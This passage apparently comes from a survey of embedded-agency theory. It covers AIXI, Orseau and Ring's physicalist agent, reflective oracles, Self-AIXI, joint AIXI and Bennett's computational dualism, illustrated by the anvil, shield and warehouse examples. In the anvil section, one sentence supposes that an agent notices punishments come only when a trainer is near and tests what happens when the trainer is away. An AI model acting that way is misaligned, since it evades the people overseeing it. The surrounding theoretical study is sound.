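Putting the agent's memory in the environment causes similar problems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes another of the pair's examples, an environment that can alter memories and always gives a reward of 0 to any deterministic reward-seeking agent. An agent that acts at random does better, with an average reward of 1 divided by the number of possible actions. More generally, an agent can't always tell whether something has altered its memory, just as Otto might not be able to tell whether a stranger who borrowed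 his notebook had changed it.

### An agent that the environment computes

The agent still has one privilege left, an outside device that runs its program and returns the result of any computation instantly. In the last stage, the environment does this computing too. The agent's proposal is then just what the world does to those bits next, so Orseau and Ring merge the two halves of each step into one:

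$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

- $\pi_t$ is the agent at step $t$, meaning the contents of all the bits that make it up. $\pi_{<t}$ lists the agents before that step, and $\pi_{1:t}$ lists those up to and including it.
- $\Pi$ is the set of possible agents, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains those that fit into $\tilde l$ bits, the longest program its makers are prepared to write. Without this limit, the best first program might be infinitely long. After the first step, the environment determines the agent's length.
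- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the universe turns the agent so far into $\pi_t$. Learning, damage, upgrades and the laws of physics all enter through this term.
- $u$ scores the sequence of agents, and $\gamma_t$ says how much step $t$ counts.
- $\arg\max$ picks out the first program with the highest value, and $\pi^*$ is that program.

*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) gives a simpler version in which utility depends only on the agent's current state: $V = E_\rho\big[\sum_t \gamma_t\, u(\pi_t)\big]$. A program's value is the weighted sum of its utility over time, averaged over everything the universe might do to it.

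The equation contains no actions, observations or rewards. It doesn't need a time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. Nobody knows how to calculate $\rho$. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it, since it stands for the universe we live in, and they suggest using a universal mixture adjusted for whatever people already know. That mixture again depends on the choice of reference machine. Hibbard says that the framework makes so few assumptions that it can describe any embedded agent but offers no way to work out the numbers.

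Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead and change according to their neighbours' states. The agent starts as a square of cells, which would measure 100 by 100 with a limit of 10,000 bits. The cells outside the square may be in any state. The square contains a pattern called the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can come in from outside and destroy the heart.

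The best agent is the starting square whose heart lasts longest on average. If the square is large enough, it may need to learn about its surroundings and respond in sophisticated ways, perhaps by avoiding gliders. Nothing in the square has to represent the goal of survival. The heart may also move away from its original cells, and it may soon become hard or impossible to tell the agent from the rest of the grid.

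### Ten steps and a shield

A small example shows what difference the definition makes. An agent can earn a reward of 1 at each of ten steps, but after each step there is a 0.1 probability that something destroys its code. It can prevent this by giving up the first reward and using that step to build a shield.

An agent that assumes its policy will always run expects 10 without the shield and 9 with it, so it doesn't build one. In fact, the unshielded code has only a 0.9 chance of reaching the second step, a $0.9^2$ chance of reaching the third, and so on. Its true value is

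$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots + 0.9^9 = \frac{1 - 0.9^{10}}{0.1} \approx 6.5$$

Orseau and Ring's equation gives this figure if $\rho$ includes the risk, and it ranks the program that builds the shield first, by 9 to 6.5.

The example assumes that no damage has occurred yet. AIXI's framework allows an environment in which rewards stop forever with a probability of 0.1 after each step, and an agent that was sure it was in this environment would also arrive at 6.5. But without past damage, the agent has no experience that favours this environment over a simpler one in which the rewards continue.

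AIXI's probabilities for its next percept can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, and prove that dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. They also prove that each risk AIXI survives shifts its belief away from the true, risky environment and towards a safe one that is otherwise identical. The only evidence for the risky environment over the safe one would be AIXI's own death, which it can't learn from.

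Suppose AIXI starts by assigning equal probability to the risky and safe environments, then survives several steps with a risk of 0.1 each before choosing whether to build the shield. After eight steps, it would still build the shield. After nine, it gives the risky environment a probability of 28%, expects a reward of about 9.03 without the shield, and doesn't build it, even though the danger is the same as at the start.

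AIXI may still be cautious about dangers it has never tested. If it has always avoided a cliff, its survival is no evidence about what would happen if it jumped, so it may go on believing that the fall would kill it. Whether an agent seeks or avoids death also depends on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards run from 0 to 1, but seeks it if all rewards are negative, because death counts as a reward of 0 in both cases. In most theories of reinforcement learning, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change what the agent does.

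### The anvil

The most vivid form of the complaint against AIXI comes from Rob Bensinger's essays of 2013 and 2014, which built on arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose engineers somehow had a computer powerful enough to run AIXI. They install it in a robot and reward it for scientific exploration. As an experiment, the robot lets an anvil fall on its own head. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

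1. Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a program that takes in actions and gives back percepts.
2. No program can compute AIXI, so none of these hypotheses contains AIXI itself. No evidence could convince it that the computer in the robot's head is doing its choosing.
3. AIXI's formula takes it for granted that AIXI will choose the best action at every future step.
4. AIXI therefore treats the anvil as one more event that might affect its percepts, and the effect might be worth knowing.

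Bensinger argued against patching AIXI with hypotheses in which the percepts stop when the anvil lands. A program that matches the past and then stops, he said, is always longer than some program that matches the past and carries on. If stopping takes 20 extra bits, AIXI begins with odds of about a million to one against it. Bensinger wanted a different kind of hypothesis, one that describes a physical world and specifies which part of it does the agent's thinking.

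Bensinger went too far in claiming that AIXI can't represent its own death at all, because the amount by which its probabilities sum to less than one represents it. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because a robot that has never been damaged has little reason to expect that an anvil will end its percepts.

Hutter has reportedly always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil. For much of history people believed in immaterial souls, and they mostly still protected their heads. According to others who have discussed the problem with Hutter, AIXI could use its camera to watch itself act, as people see their hands when they write, and so model its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its choices. Its designers could also lower its reward whenever it risked damage, a penalty that would work like pain in people, and supervise it while it learned, as parents supervise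 toddlers.

Bensinger doubted that this kind of training would be enough. Small, temporary punishments don't teach an agent to fear a permanent one. It might still suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of a cliff. It might also notice that punishments come only when a trainer's hand is near the button, and test what happens when the trainer is away. People learn about death partly by seeing others die and recognising that they themselves are the same kind of creature. AIXI could watch other machines break, but it has no hypothesis in which it is one of those machines.

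Hutter's reply is persuasive about anvils. A robot doesn't need a correct theory of its own mind to avoid things that hurt, and a warehouse machine could learn to stay away from crates. The reply is weaker when something changes the agent's thinking. AIXI can learn, as a fact about its environment, that a fault moves its left arm when it meant to move its right. But if a fault makes it reason badly, AIXI still plans as if it will reason perfectly tomorrow, because its formula has that assumption built in. People who believed in souls didn't assume this about themselves, because they knew that wine clouded their judgement.

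The same difficulty arises when an agent can upgrade itself. Hibbard proves that an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, in an environment that can affect it only through observations, will never choose to change its own policy. This result makes sense for AIXI, which has nothing to improve, but it doesn't apply to a machine with a slow processor.

### Reasoning from the inside

By 2019 the anvil was one example of a larger problem. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, had divided it into two tasks: working out what the universe is like when that universe also computes the agent, and achieving goals there. Demski and Garrabrant, whose Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, list four features of embedded agents:

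- They have no well-defined input and output channels. If the world contains a copy of Emmy, for instance, it isn't clear whether she is choosing for one body or two.
- They are smaller than their environment. Emmy can't hold even one complete and accurate model of the world in her head, whereas proofs about AIXI usually assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves, so Emmy has to work out whether a smarter version of herself would still want what she wants.
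- They consist of parts similar to the rest of the environment, and these parts can change or work against one another.

The features overlap, and Demski and Garrabrant had no theory that covered them all. Researchers have tried to develop parts of such a theory using reflective oracles and agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent can go wrong just because it knows itself too well. The agent must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and it knows its own code and the rules of the game. It looks for a proof of what it would get from each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 would leave it better off, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

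1. Consider the statement "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing."
2. If the agent proved this statement, it would take the $5.
3. The statement would then be true. Its first half is obviously true, and its second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the agent can prove *that*. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement itself.

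Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Alexei, who plays his video game from outside, doesn't have this problem, because he isn't part of what he is reasoning about.

Orseau and Ring avoid such puzzles because the agent in their definition never has to choose. Their equation calculates how well each possible first program would do in the world and selects the best, whether or not that program reasons about itself. They say the only real choice is made by whatever wrote the first program, such as its programmers. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this defines an agent's intelligence from outside. The agent is now in the world, but using the equation still requires someone outside the world who can survey every possible program and future.

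This objection is strong against a theory of how an agent should think but weaker against a definition of intelligence, because an evaluator can score an agent without being part of its environment. However, Orseau and Ring also hoped for an equation whose solution somebody could build. Their programmers would have to find that solution from inside the world, with brains smaller than the world.

### Which bits are the agent?

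In AIXI's framework, the agent is whatever chooses the actions, whereas in the physicalist definition it starts as some bits on the world's tape, with no special status. Orseau and Ring recognise that this raises questions about what an agent is and what it means for one to live or die. They write that after the first steps, $\pi_t$ may be no more than "a window onto that part of the environment" that determines the score. The window could follow the heart around the grid, stay on the original square or cover the whole grid. If a glider destroyed the heart and an identical one formed elsewhere by chance, the choice of window would determine whether the agent had died.

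It might be enough to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment wherever it is useful. Russell and Subramanian call an agent "just a physical entity that we wish to view" in terms of perceptions and actions. People already treat companies and ant colonies this way, and it works well when everyone agrees on the boundary. But the intelligence score then depends on an observer's choice of boundary, as Legg and Hutter's score depends on a choice of reference machine.

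Under Leuenberger's similarity rule, an agent whose present state is $a$ should give the utility of another state $b$ a weight roughly proportional to $2^{-K(b \mid a)}$, where $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $b$ from $a$. Each extra bit in that program halves the weight, so being the same agent becomes a matter of degree. The rule could help with copies and damaged memories, but it takes the present state as given, so someone must first decide which bits to compare.

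In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), Weinbaum and Veitas object that the standard definition of intelligence starts with an agent that is already separate from its environment and already has goals. Real agents have to form first, and the process that forms them may itself show a kind of intelligence. Babies, for example, learn to talk even though nothing they say at first is clear. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore define intelligence as the process through which agents and their worlds take shape. They think the question of what it means to *become* intelligent comes before the question of what it means to be intelligent.

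Weinbaum and Veitas are right that Legg and Hutter's measure leaves this process out. The equation for $\pi^*$ does too, since it begins with a finished program. But the origin of a thing isn't usually part of its definition. A biologist can measure how fast a cheetah runs without knowing how cheetahs evolved. Weinbaum and Veitas also concede that nobody can ever speak clearly about their concept, so it can't be used to decide which of two machines is more intelligent.

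The physicalist definition may also fail to define intelligence at all, because a pattern can score highly through toughness alone. In the Game of Life, a block of four live cells never changes unless something disturbs it. If gliders are rare, the best way to preserve a heart may be to make it a block and leave the rest of the square empty. The highest-scoring pattern would then be no more intelligent than a rock. In a more dangerous grid, the pattern might have to detect and dodge gliders, but a thick wall might do just as well. Orseau and Ring give some of the credit for the survival of intelligent agents to "our protective skulls". Their definition scores the whole pattern, so the skull would count toward the score along with the brain, which supporters of an embodied definition may welcome.

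Legg and Hutter avoided this problem by testing a policy in every computable environment, so being good at one thing was not enough. The physicalist equation can average over many possible universes, but it uses only one utility function. A theorist could also average over many utility functions, so that a wall would do badly whenever the goal was to find or build something, but would then have to decide how much weight each function gets. For any starting pattern, however stupid, there is a utility function that gives 1 forever to an agent that began as that pattern and 0 to all others, and if that function has enough weight, the pattern ranks first.

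## Repairs that keep the record of actions and observations, 2015 to 2026

Orseau and Ring put the agent inside its world, but they gave up separate actions, observations and rewards to do it, and nobody can calculate the result. Other researchers have tried a smaller repair that keeps the history of actions and percepts and lets the agent predict its own actions, as it already predicts its percepts.

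The main obstacle is that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Each of those environments is *lower semicomputable*, which means that a program can approach its probabilities with estimates that only rise. AIXI also has to compare actions, and it can't use rising estimates to establish for certain that one action is better than another, because the lower estimate might still overtake the higher one. Worlds that contain AIXI itself or a second AIXI are therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses, and the proofs that its predictions become accurate don't apply to them.

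Adding the missing world to the hypotheses doesn't help. Suppose two agents play a game, and the first adds the second's strategy to the strategies it considers. This changes the first agent's beliefs, so its own best strategy may change too. The second agent then has to add that new strategy, which may change the second agent's best strategy, and so on. The agents need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses of players whose beliefs cover that set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues trace this "grain of truth problem" to work in game theory from 1993 in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). For decades, the only known solutions covered small sets of strategies.

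### Reflective oracles

The first way round the obstacle used an imaginary device called an *oracle*, which in computer science is a black box that answers questions no ordinary program could answer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) described one that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine $M$ outputs 1 greater than $p$?" Unusually, $M$ may consult the same oracle.

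The oracle can avoid contradiction when a machine asks about itself, because it may answer at random when the machine's probability of outputting 1 is exactly $p$, the threshold in the question. For example, a machine could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then output 0 if the oracle says yes and 1 if it says no. If the oracle always said yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always said no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be false. If it says yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, so its probability is exactly 0.5 and the random answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle answers all such questions consistently.

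An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. In one of their examples, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If $20 has a utility of 1 and $15 a utility of 0.75, the procedure is as follows:

1. The agent describes a test machine that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12\,(u_1 - u_0 + 1)$, where $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the utilities of the two actions. Here that is $\tfrac12\,(0.75 - 1 + 1) = 0.375$.
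2. It asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 0.5, which is true only if action 1 is better.
3. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0 and gets $20.

The agent never has to simulate the world, so it can't get stuck in an endless loop when the world contains other agents that are reasoning about it. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Two ordinary programs can't both predict each other, because whichever one expects to lose will switch. With a reflective oracle, each plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a theory in which players are no more special than rocks or clouds, and in this one, the other player is part of the environment.

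*Reflective AIXI* applies the idea to Hutter's agent. The agent and its hypotheses are all machines that can consult a reflective oracle, so the hypotheses can include worlds that contain the agent. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have settled. Wyeth and colleagues used such an oracle to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the set. If the players explore by Thompson sampling, their play approaches an equilibrium even if they don't know at first that other players exist.

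The oracle reintroduces an arbitrary choice, however, because many reflective oracles exist, and the one chosen determines what counts as the answer of a machine that might run forever without giving one. The proofs also require all players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, but consider it more sensible when a single agent is predicting itself.

### Self-AIXI

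Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced an agent of that kind, Self-AIXI, in 2023. Whereas AIXI plans all its future actions, Self-AIXI chooses only its next one and *predicts* the rest:

1. It has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about which policy it is following.
2. For each possible next action, it estimates the total reward if it takes that action and then behaves as its self-model predicts.
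3. It takes the action with the highest estimate.
4. It updates its beliefs about the environment from the percept, and its beliefs about itself from the action.

This can amount to more than one step of planning. The self-model can learn to predict that the agent will look one step ahead, and looking one step beyond that prediction is like looking two steps ahead. As the self-model learns to predict this new behavior in turn, the agent in effect plans further and further ahead. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan similarly, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

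Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI would eventually act as well as AIXI, but they assumed that Self-AIXI's actual policy was among the policies it considered. Wyeth and colleagues showed that reflective oracles can guarantee this. Catt and colleagues also assumed, roughly, that an unusual action wouldn't make the self-model's predictions much worse. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that this second assumption can fail. For some choice of reference machine and some computable environment, an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead never learns to act as well as its own beliefs would allow.

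An agent could get stuck because it is wrong about its own behaviour, rather than about the world as the dogmatic AIXI was. Suppose that in each round it can stay outside a door and collect 0.3, or open the door, which earns nothing, and then take a reward of 1. Using its self-model, the agent predicts only a 20% chance that it would take the reward once the door was open. Opening the door therefore seems to be worth 0.2, so the agent stays outside. In fact it would take the reward every time, because one step of planning is enough once the door is open, but it never opens the door and so never finds this out.

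Kim and Lee added random exploration to Self-AIXI, which deals with this trap because the agent eventually opens the door and sees what it does next.

### Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI still separates its beliefs about itself from its beliefs about the world. The most direct way to remove the separation is to apply Solomonoff's method to the whole record, actions included. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that researchers had usually assumed this would fail without proving it. They called the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. If $\xi(x)$ is the universal prior of a record $x$, joint AIXI predicts the percept $e_t$ that will follow history $h$ and action $a_t$ with

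$$\xi(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \frac{\xi(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi(h\,a_t)}$$

It then uses these predictions to plan as AIXI does. Unlike AIXI's hypotheses, its hypotheses also predict actions, so each action is evidence about which hypothesis is true.

Suppose joint AIXI controls a warehouse arm and has two equally likely hypotheses. In the first, the arm is sound, the controller sends the command "lift" 80% of the time, and a lift succeeds 90% of the time. In the second, the arm is worn, the controller sends "lift" 20% of the time, and a lift succeeds 40% of the time. A dualist agent with the same beliefs about the arm would give a lift a 65% chance of success. Joint AIXI treats its own choice of "lift" as evidence that the arm is sound, so it raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 80% and predicts an 80% chance of success.

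This is a form of *evidential decision theory*, which ranks actions by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that each had been taken. *Causal decision theory* counts only an action's effects, and sending a command doesn't repair an arm. Joint AIXI's prediction is reasonable if sound arms are associated with frequent lifting, but mistaken if the agent chooses "lift" only because doing so makes the arm look sound.

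Wyeth and Hutter tested the joint model on what may be the simplest environment that responds to an agent at all, an echo. The agent sends 0 or 1, and the percept repeats it:

$$\mu(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e_t = a_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

AIXI's ordinary dualist model learns the echo whatever the agent does. Suppose the echo program is 4 bits long and so has a weight of 1/16. Its predictions are always correct, so the mixture must give the true percepts a combined probability of at least 1/16, however long the record becomes. If the mixture gave the correct percept a probability of 0.9 or less on 27 occasions, the combined probability would fall below 1/16, so this can happen at most 26 times.

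The joint model has no such guarantee, because its programs must also account for the actions. Wyeth and Hutter adapted a theorem from 2011 to prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint model never learns to predict the echo with near certainty. Its probability for the correct percept falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often.

However, the joint model assigns little probability to the wrong percept. Like AIXI's, its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, because some programs match the record so far and then print nothing more. Suppose that at some step the joint model gives the correct percept a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, leaving 0.399 unassigned. *Normalisation* divides both probabilities by their sum, 0.601, which raises the correct percept's probability to 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter proved that a normalised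 joint model eventually learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Together, the two theorems imply that the joint model's lasting uncertainty about the echo is almost entirely uncertainty about whether the record will continue.

If unassigned probability stands for the chance of imminent death, as Martin and colleagues proposed for AIXI, the joint model assigns a probability close to 1 that any echo will match, but its probability that the agent is about to die keeps returning to a substantial level. Normalisation removes this probability of death by ruling out a record that ends. The agent can still consider worlds in which its rewards stop forever, but normalisation is an awkward repair for a theory meant to put a breakable agent into the world.

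The positive result doesn't show how long learning takes, and it covers only environments without chance, so it excludes even the coin game. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to random environments but leave the question open.

The negative result may matter less in practice than it seems, because it requires an adversary to choose the actions, and no program could generate the sequence the adversary uses. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce a sequence like it. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case because joint AIXI, like AIXI, isn't among its own hypotheses, which makes it hard to prove anything useful about the actions it would take. Nobody yet knows whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in ordinary environments.

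### Agents that model one another

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), coauthored by Hutter, combines a joint model with an oracle. Each agent's hypotheses are *universes*, programs that produce the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Each universe contains the agent and possibly other agents, and the agent updates a single set of beliefs after every action and percept.

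The paper shows that reflective oracles can support such agents, and introduces an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. This oracle answers questions about the agent's own prediction model, such as "Given this record, is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than $p$?" The model is a mixture of programs that can consult the oracle, so the oracle's answers must be consistent with a mixture that depends on them. The paper proves that such an oracle exists. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't supply answers for programs that never finish. The tradeoff is that all the agents must share one prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so it can't plan infinitely far ahead.

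With either oracle, the hypotheses the agents consider include a universe that contains them. Their predictions therefore converge on the truth about their percepts, their own actions and one another. The paper also proves that a group of these agents eventually comes close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent acts optimally given its beliefs and nothing it experiences contradicts them. The proof for agents that use the new oracle requires them to look ever further ahead as time passes.

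Another theorem concerns the prior. If $\lambda$ is a universe made up of a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$, the paper measures the similarity of the two, roughly, by

$$K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\lambda)$$

The similarity between an agent and its environment is the number of bits saved by describing them together. Suppose a warehouse contains two machines with the same 1,000-bit program. If the first machine is the agent, its environment, which includes the second machine, might take 1,100 bits to describe, for a total of 2,100 bits. Describing the whole universe at once might take 1,150 bits, because the shared program needs to be included only once. The saving is 950 bits, so the prior gives this universe about $2^{950}$ times the weight it would have if agent and environment were independent. The paper proves that, for every choice of reference machine, some agents and environments have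 a similarity as large as one likes.

This matters in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the other player is an exact copy that will make the same choice, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. If the other player's choice is independent, defecting yields 1 more whatever that player does. An agent that reasons evidentially therefore cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy. Under classical game theory, a player should defect even against a copy, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

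The paper defends cooperation by arguing that causal reasoning suits an agent that intervenes in a system from outside, whereas an embedded agent's decision is itself an event in the universe. A causal theorist can reply that this does not change what the copy will do. The paper also concedes that a dualist agent would cooperate if it gave enough weight to an environment that copies its actions, although the agent would be wrong about why cooperation works. The embedded prior provides a better reason to expect a copy, because a universe that uses one program twice is simpler than one with two unrelated programs.

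The joint model does not solve the problem of the dogmatic prior either. For any fixed set of deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. The problem may be even worse for an embedded agent. Like a dualist agent, it might believe that a new action would cause a disaster, but it might also take its own departure from habit as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

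### Speed, energy and wear

These repairs partly meet the embodied critics' objections. They differ in where they put the agent's beliefs about itself, whether its hypotheses can contain the agent, and whether the agent can represent the record ending.

| Agent | Beliefs about its own actions | Can its hypotheses contain it? | Can the record end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None | No | Yes |
| Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle | Separate from its beliefs about the world | Yes | No, because the oracle fills the gap |
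| Joint AIXI | Part of one joint model | No | Yes, unless normalised |
| Embedded agent with the new oracle | Part of one joint model | Yes | Yes |

A self-model can represent the possibility that damage might make the agent choose badly, which AIXI's planning leaves out. Suppose a warehouse machine's self-model has learned from minor knocks that a blow to the machine's chip scrambles its later commands. Command A yields a reward of 0.5 now and leaves the chip intact, while command B yields 0.8 now but drops a crate on the chip. At the next step, the right command will yield 1. The self-model predicts a 95% chance that the machine will send that command after A, but only a 10% chance after B.

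An agent that looks one step ahead and then relies on its self-model values A at $0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45$ and B at $0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9$, so it chooses A and protects the chip. The fully optimal planner in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also has a self-model but doesn't use it when planning, and instead assumes that it will make the best choice at every later step. It values A at 1.5 and B at 1.8, so it chooses B and the crate falls.

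The other agent stayed outside the door because it also relied on its self-model. It wrongly predicted that it would act badly later. The warehouse machine's low prediction about its own behaviour is correct, but the machine can't check it without risking the chip. Looking further ahead would get the other agent through the door, but it would also make the warehouse machine rely less on its warning about the crate.

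None of the repaired agents has to act within a time limit, because the environment still waits for each action. The limit on consulting the new oracle applies only to the number of questions, so an agent can compute endlessly between them. Wyeth and Hutter call unlimited computing a serious limitation of reflective AIXI, partly because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

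These theories can represent energy and wear only as facts about the world. A universe can include a battery that runs down or a joint that wears out, and an agent can learn to recharge the battery and spare the joint. But the agent's policy is still a rule that maps histories to actions. It doesn't represent how long the agent thought or how much power the thinking used, so the agent can't decide to think less because its battery is low.

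Some reinforcement-learning researchers start from these limits. Their *big world hypothesis* is that the world is far larger than any agent in it, so an agent can never represent the world completely and has to keep adapting with the memory and time it has. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy is such an agent. The convergence theorems for embedded agents don't cover her, because they assume that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses and that the agent has enough computing power to weigh them all.

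The repairs also don't change the case of the two warehouse machines. An agent's beliefs still depend only on its prior and its history, even when the history includes its own actions as events to predict. If both machines have the same prior and identical records, they assign the same probability to a crate ending their thinking, even though the crates can reach only one machine's chip.

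## Bennett's argument that intelligent software is a form of dualism, 2022 to 2025

These repairs all leave the two warehouse machines tied. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, thinks the underlying problem is the idea that a program can be intelligent at all. Bennett (2022) argued in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* that AIXI repeats Descartes's separation of mind from body. Bennett (2023) called this mistake *computational dualism*, with software in the role of the mind and hardware in the role of the body. Descartes thought the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain, carried messages between mind and body, and Bennett thinks AI researchers have given that role to a Turing machine.

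The argument uses three functions, which Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines most explicitly. Let $f_1$ be a program, $f_2$ the hardware that runs it, and $f_3$ the world, including whoever decides whether the program did its job. The hardware turns the program into behaviour, and the world turns the behaviour into success (1) or failure (0):

$$\text{success} = f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

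Nothing about success follows from $f_1$ alone, because changing $f_2$ or $f_3$ can change the result while $f_1$ stays the same. For example, machine code that sorts parcels perfectly on one make of chip may do nothing useful on another, where the same bits stand for different instructions.

Bennett also argues that treating hardware as the foundation would repeat the dualist mistake one level down. A Python script depends on an interpreter, usually written in C. A compiler turns the interpreter into machine code, which a chip executes according to the laws of physics. In the doctoral thesis *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) calls this series of layers "the Stack" and leaves open whether it has a bottom.

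In 2022 Bennett expressed the alternative by changing the order of the functions to $f_2(f_3(f_1))$. The universe becomes the only interpreter, and the mind becomes part of what the universe runs. The full theory, which Bennett calls *pancomputational enactivism*, combines enactivism with pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system computes.

### What a body can express

The theory replaces actions and percepts with facts. These definitions mostly follow Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*:

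- A *state* is one way the whole environment could be. The theory assumes nothing about what a state contains, only that states differ from one another.
- A *declarative program* is a set of states. It is true in the states it contains and false in all others, so "fact" is a simpler name for it.
- A *vocabulary*, $\mathfrak{v}$, is the set of facts that a given physical system can express. Bennett calls such a system an *abstraction layer*.
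- A *statement* is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together.
- The *extension* of a statement $x$, written $E_x$, is the set of all statements that contain every fact in $x$, including $x$ itself.
- The *weakness* of a statement is the size of its extension. A weaker statement rules out less.
- A *task* consists of a set of inputs, $I$, and a set of correct outputs, $O$. Inputs and outputs are both statements, and an output keeps all the facts in an input and may add more.

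Bennett also gives "policy" a new meaning. In AIXI's framework, a policy maps histories to actions, but here a policy $\pi$ is a statement that limits which outputs a system can choose. It is correct if, among all the outputs available for the task's inputs, it allows exactly the correct ones:

$$E_I \cap E_\pi = O$$

The thesis illustrates vocabularies with a NAND gate, a component from which engineers can build a computer. It has two inputs and one output, and the output is off only when both inputs are on. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "first input on", "second input on" and "output on", each true only while the gate is working. Any two of these facts can be true together, but all three can't, so the three together don't form a statement. This rule follows from how the gate works, so no programmer has to add it.

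The theory has no rewards or turns. An output is either correct or not, and a whole course of action can count as one output. In chess, the input might be a board position, and a correct output might be a sequence of moves from there that ends in a win.

### The weaker rule

One example is a world with four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The vocabulary has four facts: "first bit 0", "first bit 1", "second bit 0" and "second bit 1". They form nine statements: the four facts on their own, the four pairs whose facts don't contradict each other, and the empty statement, which contains no facts.

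Suppose a task's only input is "second bit 0". A system could leave it unchanged, add "first bit 0" or add "first bit 1", and the correct output adds "first bit 0". Two policies allow exactly that output:

| Policy | Statements in its extension | Weakness | Correct for "second bit 0"? | Correct after "second bit 1" is added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit 0 | Itself; both bits 0; first bit 0 and second bit 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
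| Both bits 0 | Itself | 1 | Yes | No |

Then the task gains a new input, "second bit 1", and the correct output again adds "first bit 0". The policy "first bit 0" still works, but "both bits 0" contradicts the new input and so allows no output. Both policies fitted the first input perfectly, but "both bits 0" was more specific than it needed to be.

Bennett calls the smaller task a *child* of the larger one, defines learning as generalising from child to parent, and considers a system more intelligent if it needs fewer examples to do this. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) concludes that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary" and proposes calling this principle "Bennett's Razor".

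Choosing the weaker policy is different from applying Occam's razor, although the weaker policy in the example is also the shorter one. "All things are blue crabs" is short but rules out almost everything. Bennett also constructs a case in which two policies fit the same task, one containing one fact and the other containing two. The shorter policy is compatible with two of the six statements in that case and the longer policy with four, so choosing by weakness means choosing the longer one.

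A different body can make the general rule impossible to express. Suppose another machine in the two-bit world has the single fact "the state is 00" in place of both facts about the first bit. It can handle the input "second bit 0" by adding "the state is 00". But that fact contradicts the input "second bit 1", and no other fact in the vocabulary is about the first bit. The machine can't express the correct output for that input, so it can't learn the rule "first bit 0" however many examples it sees.

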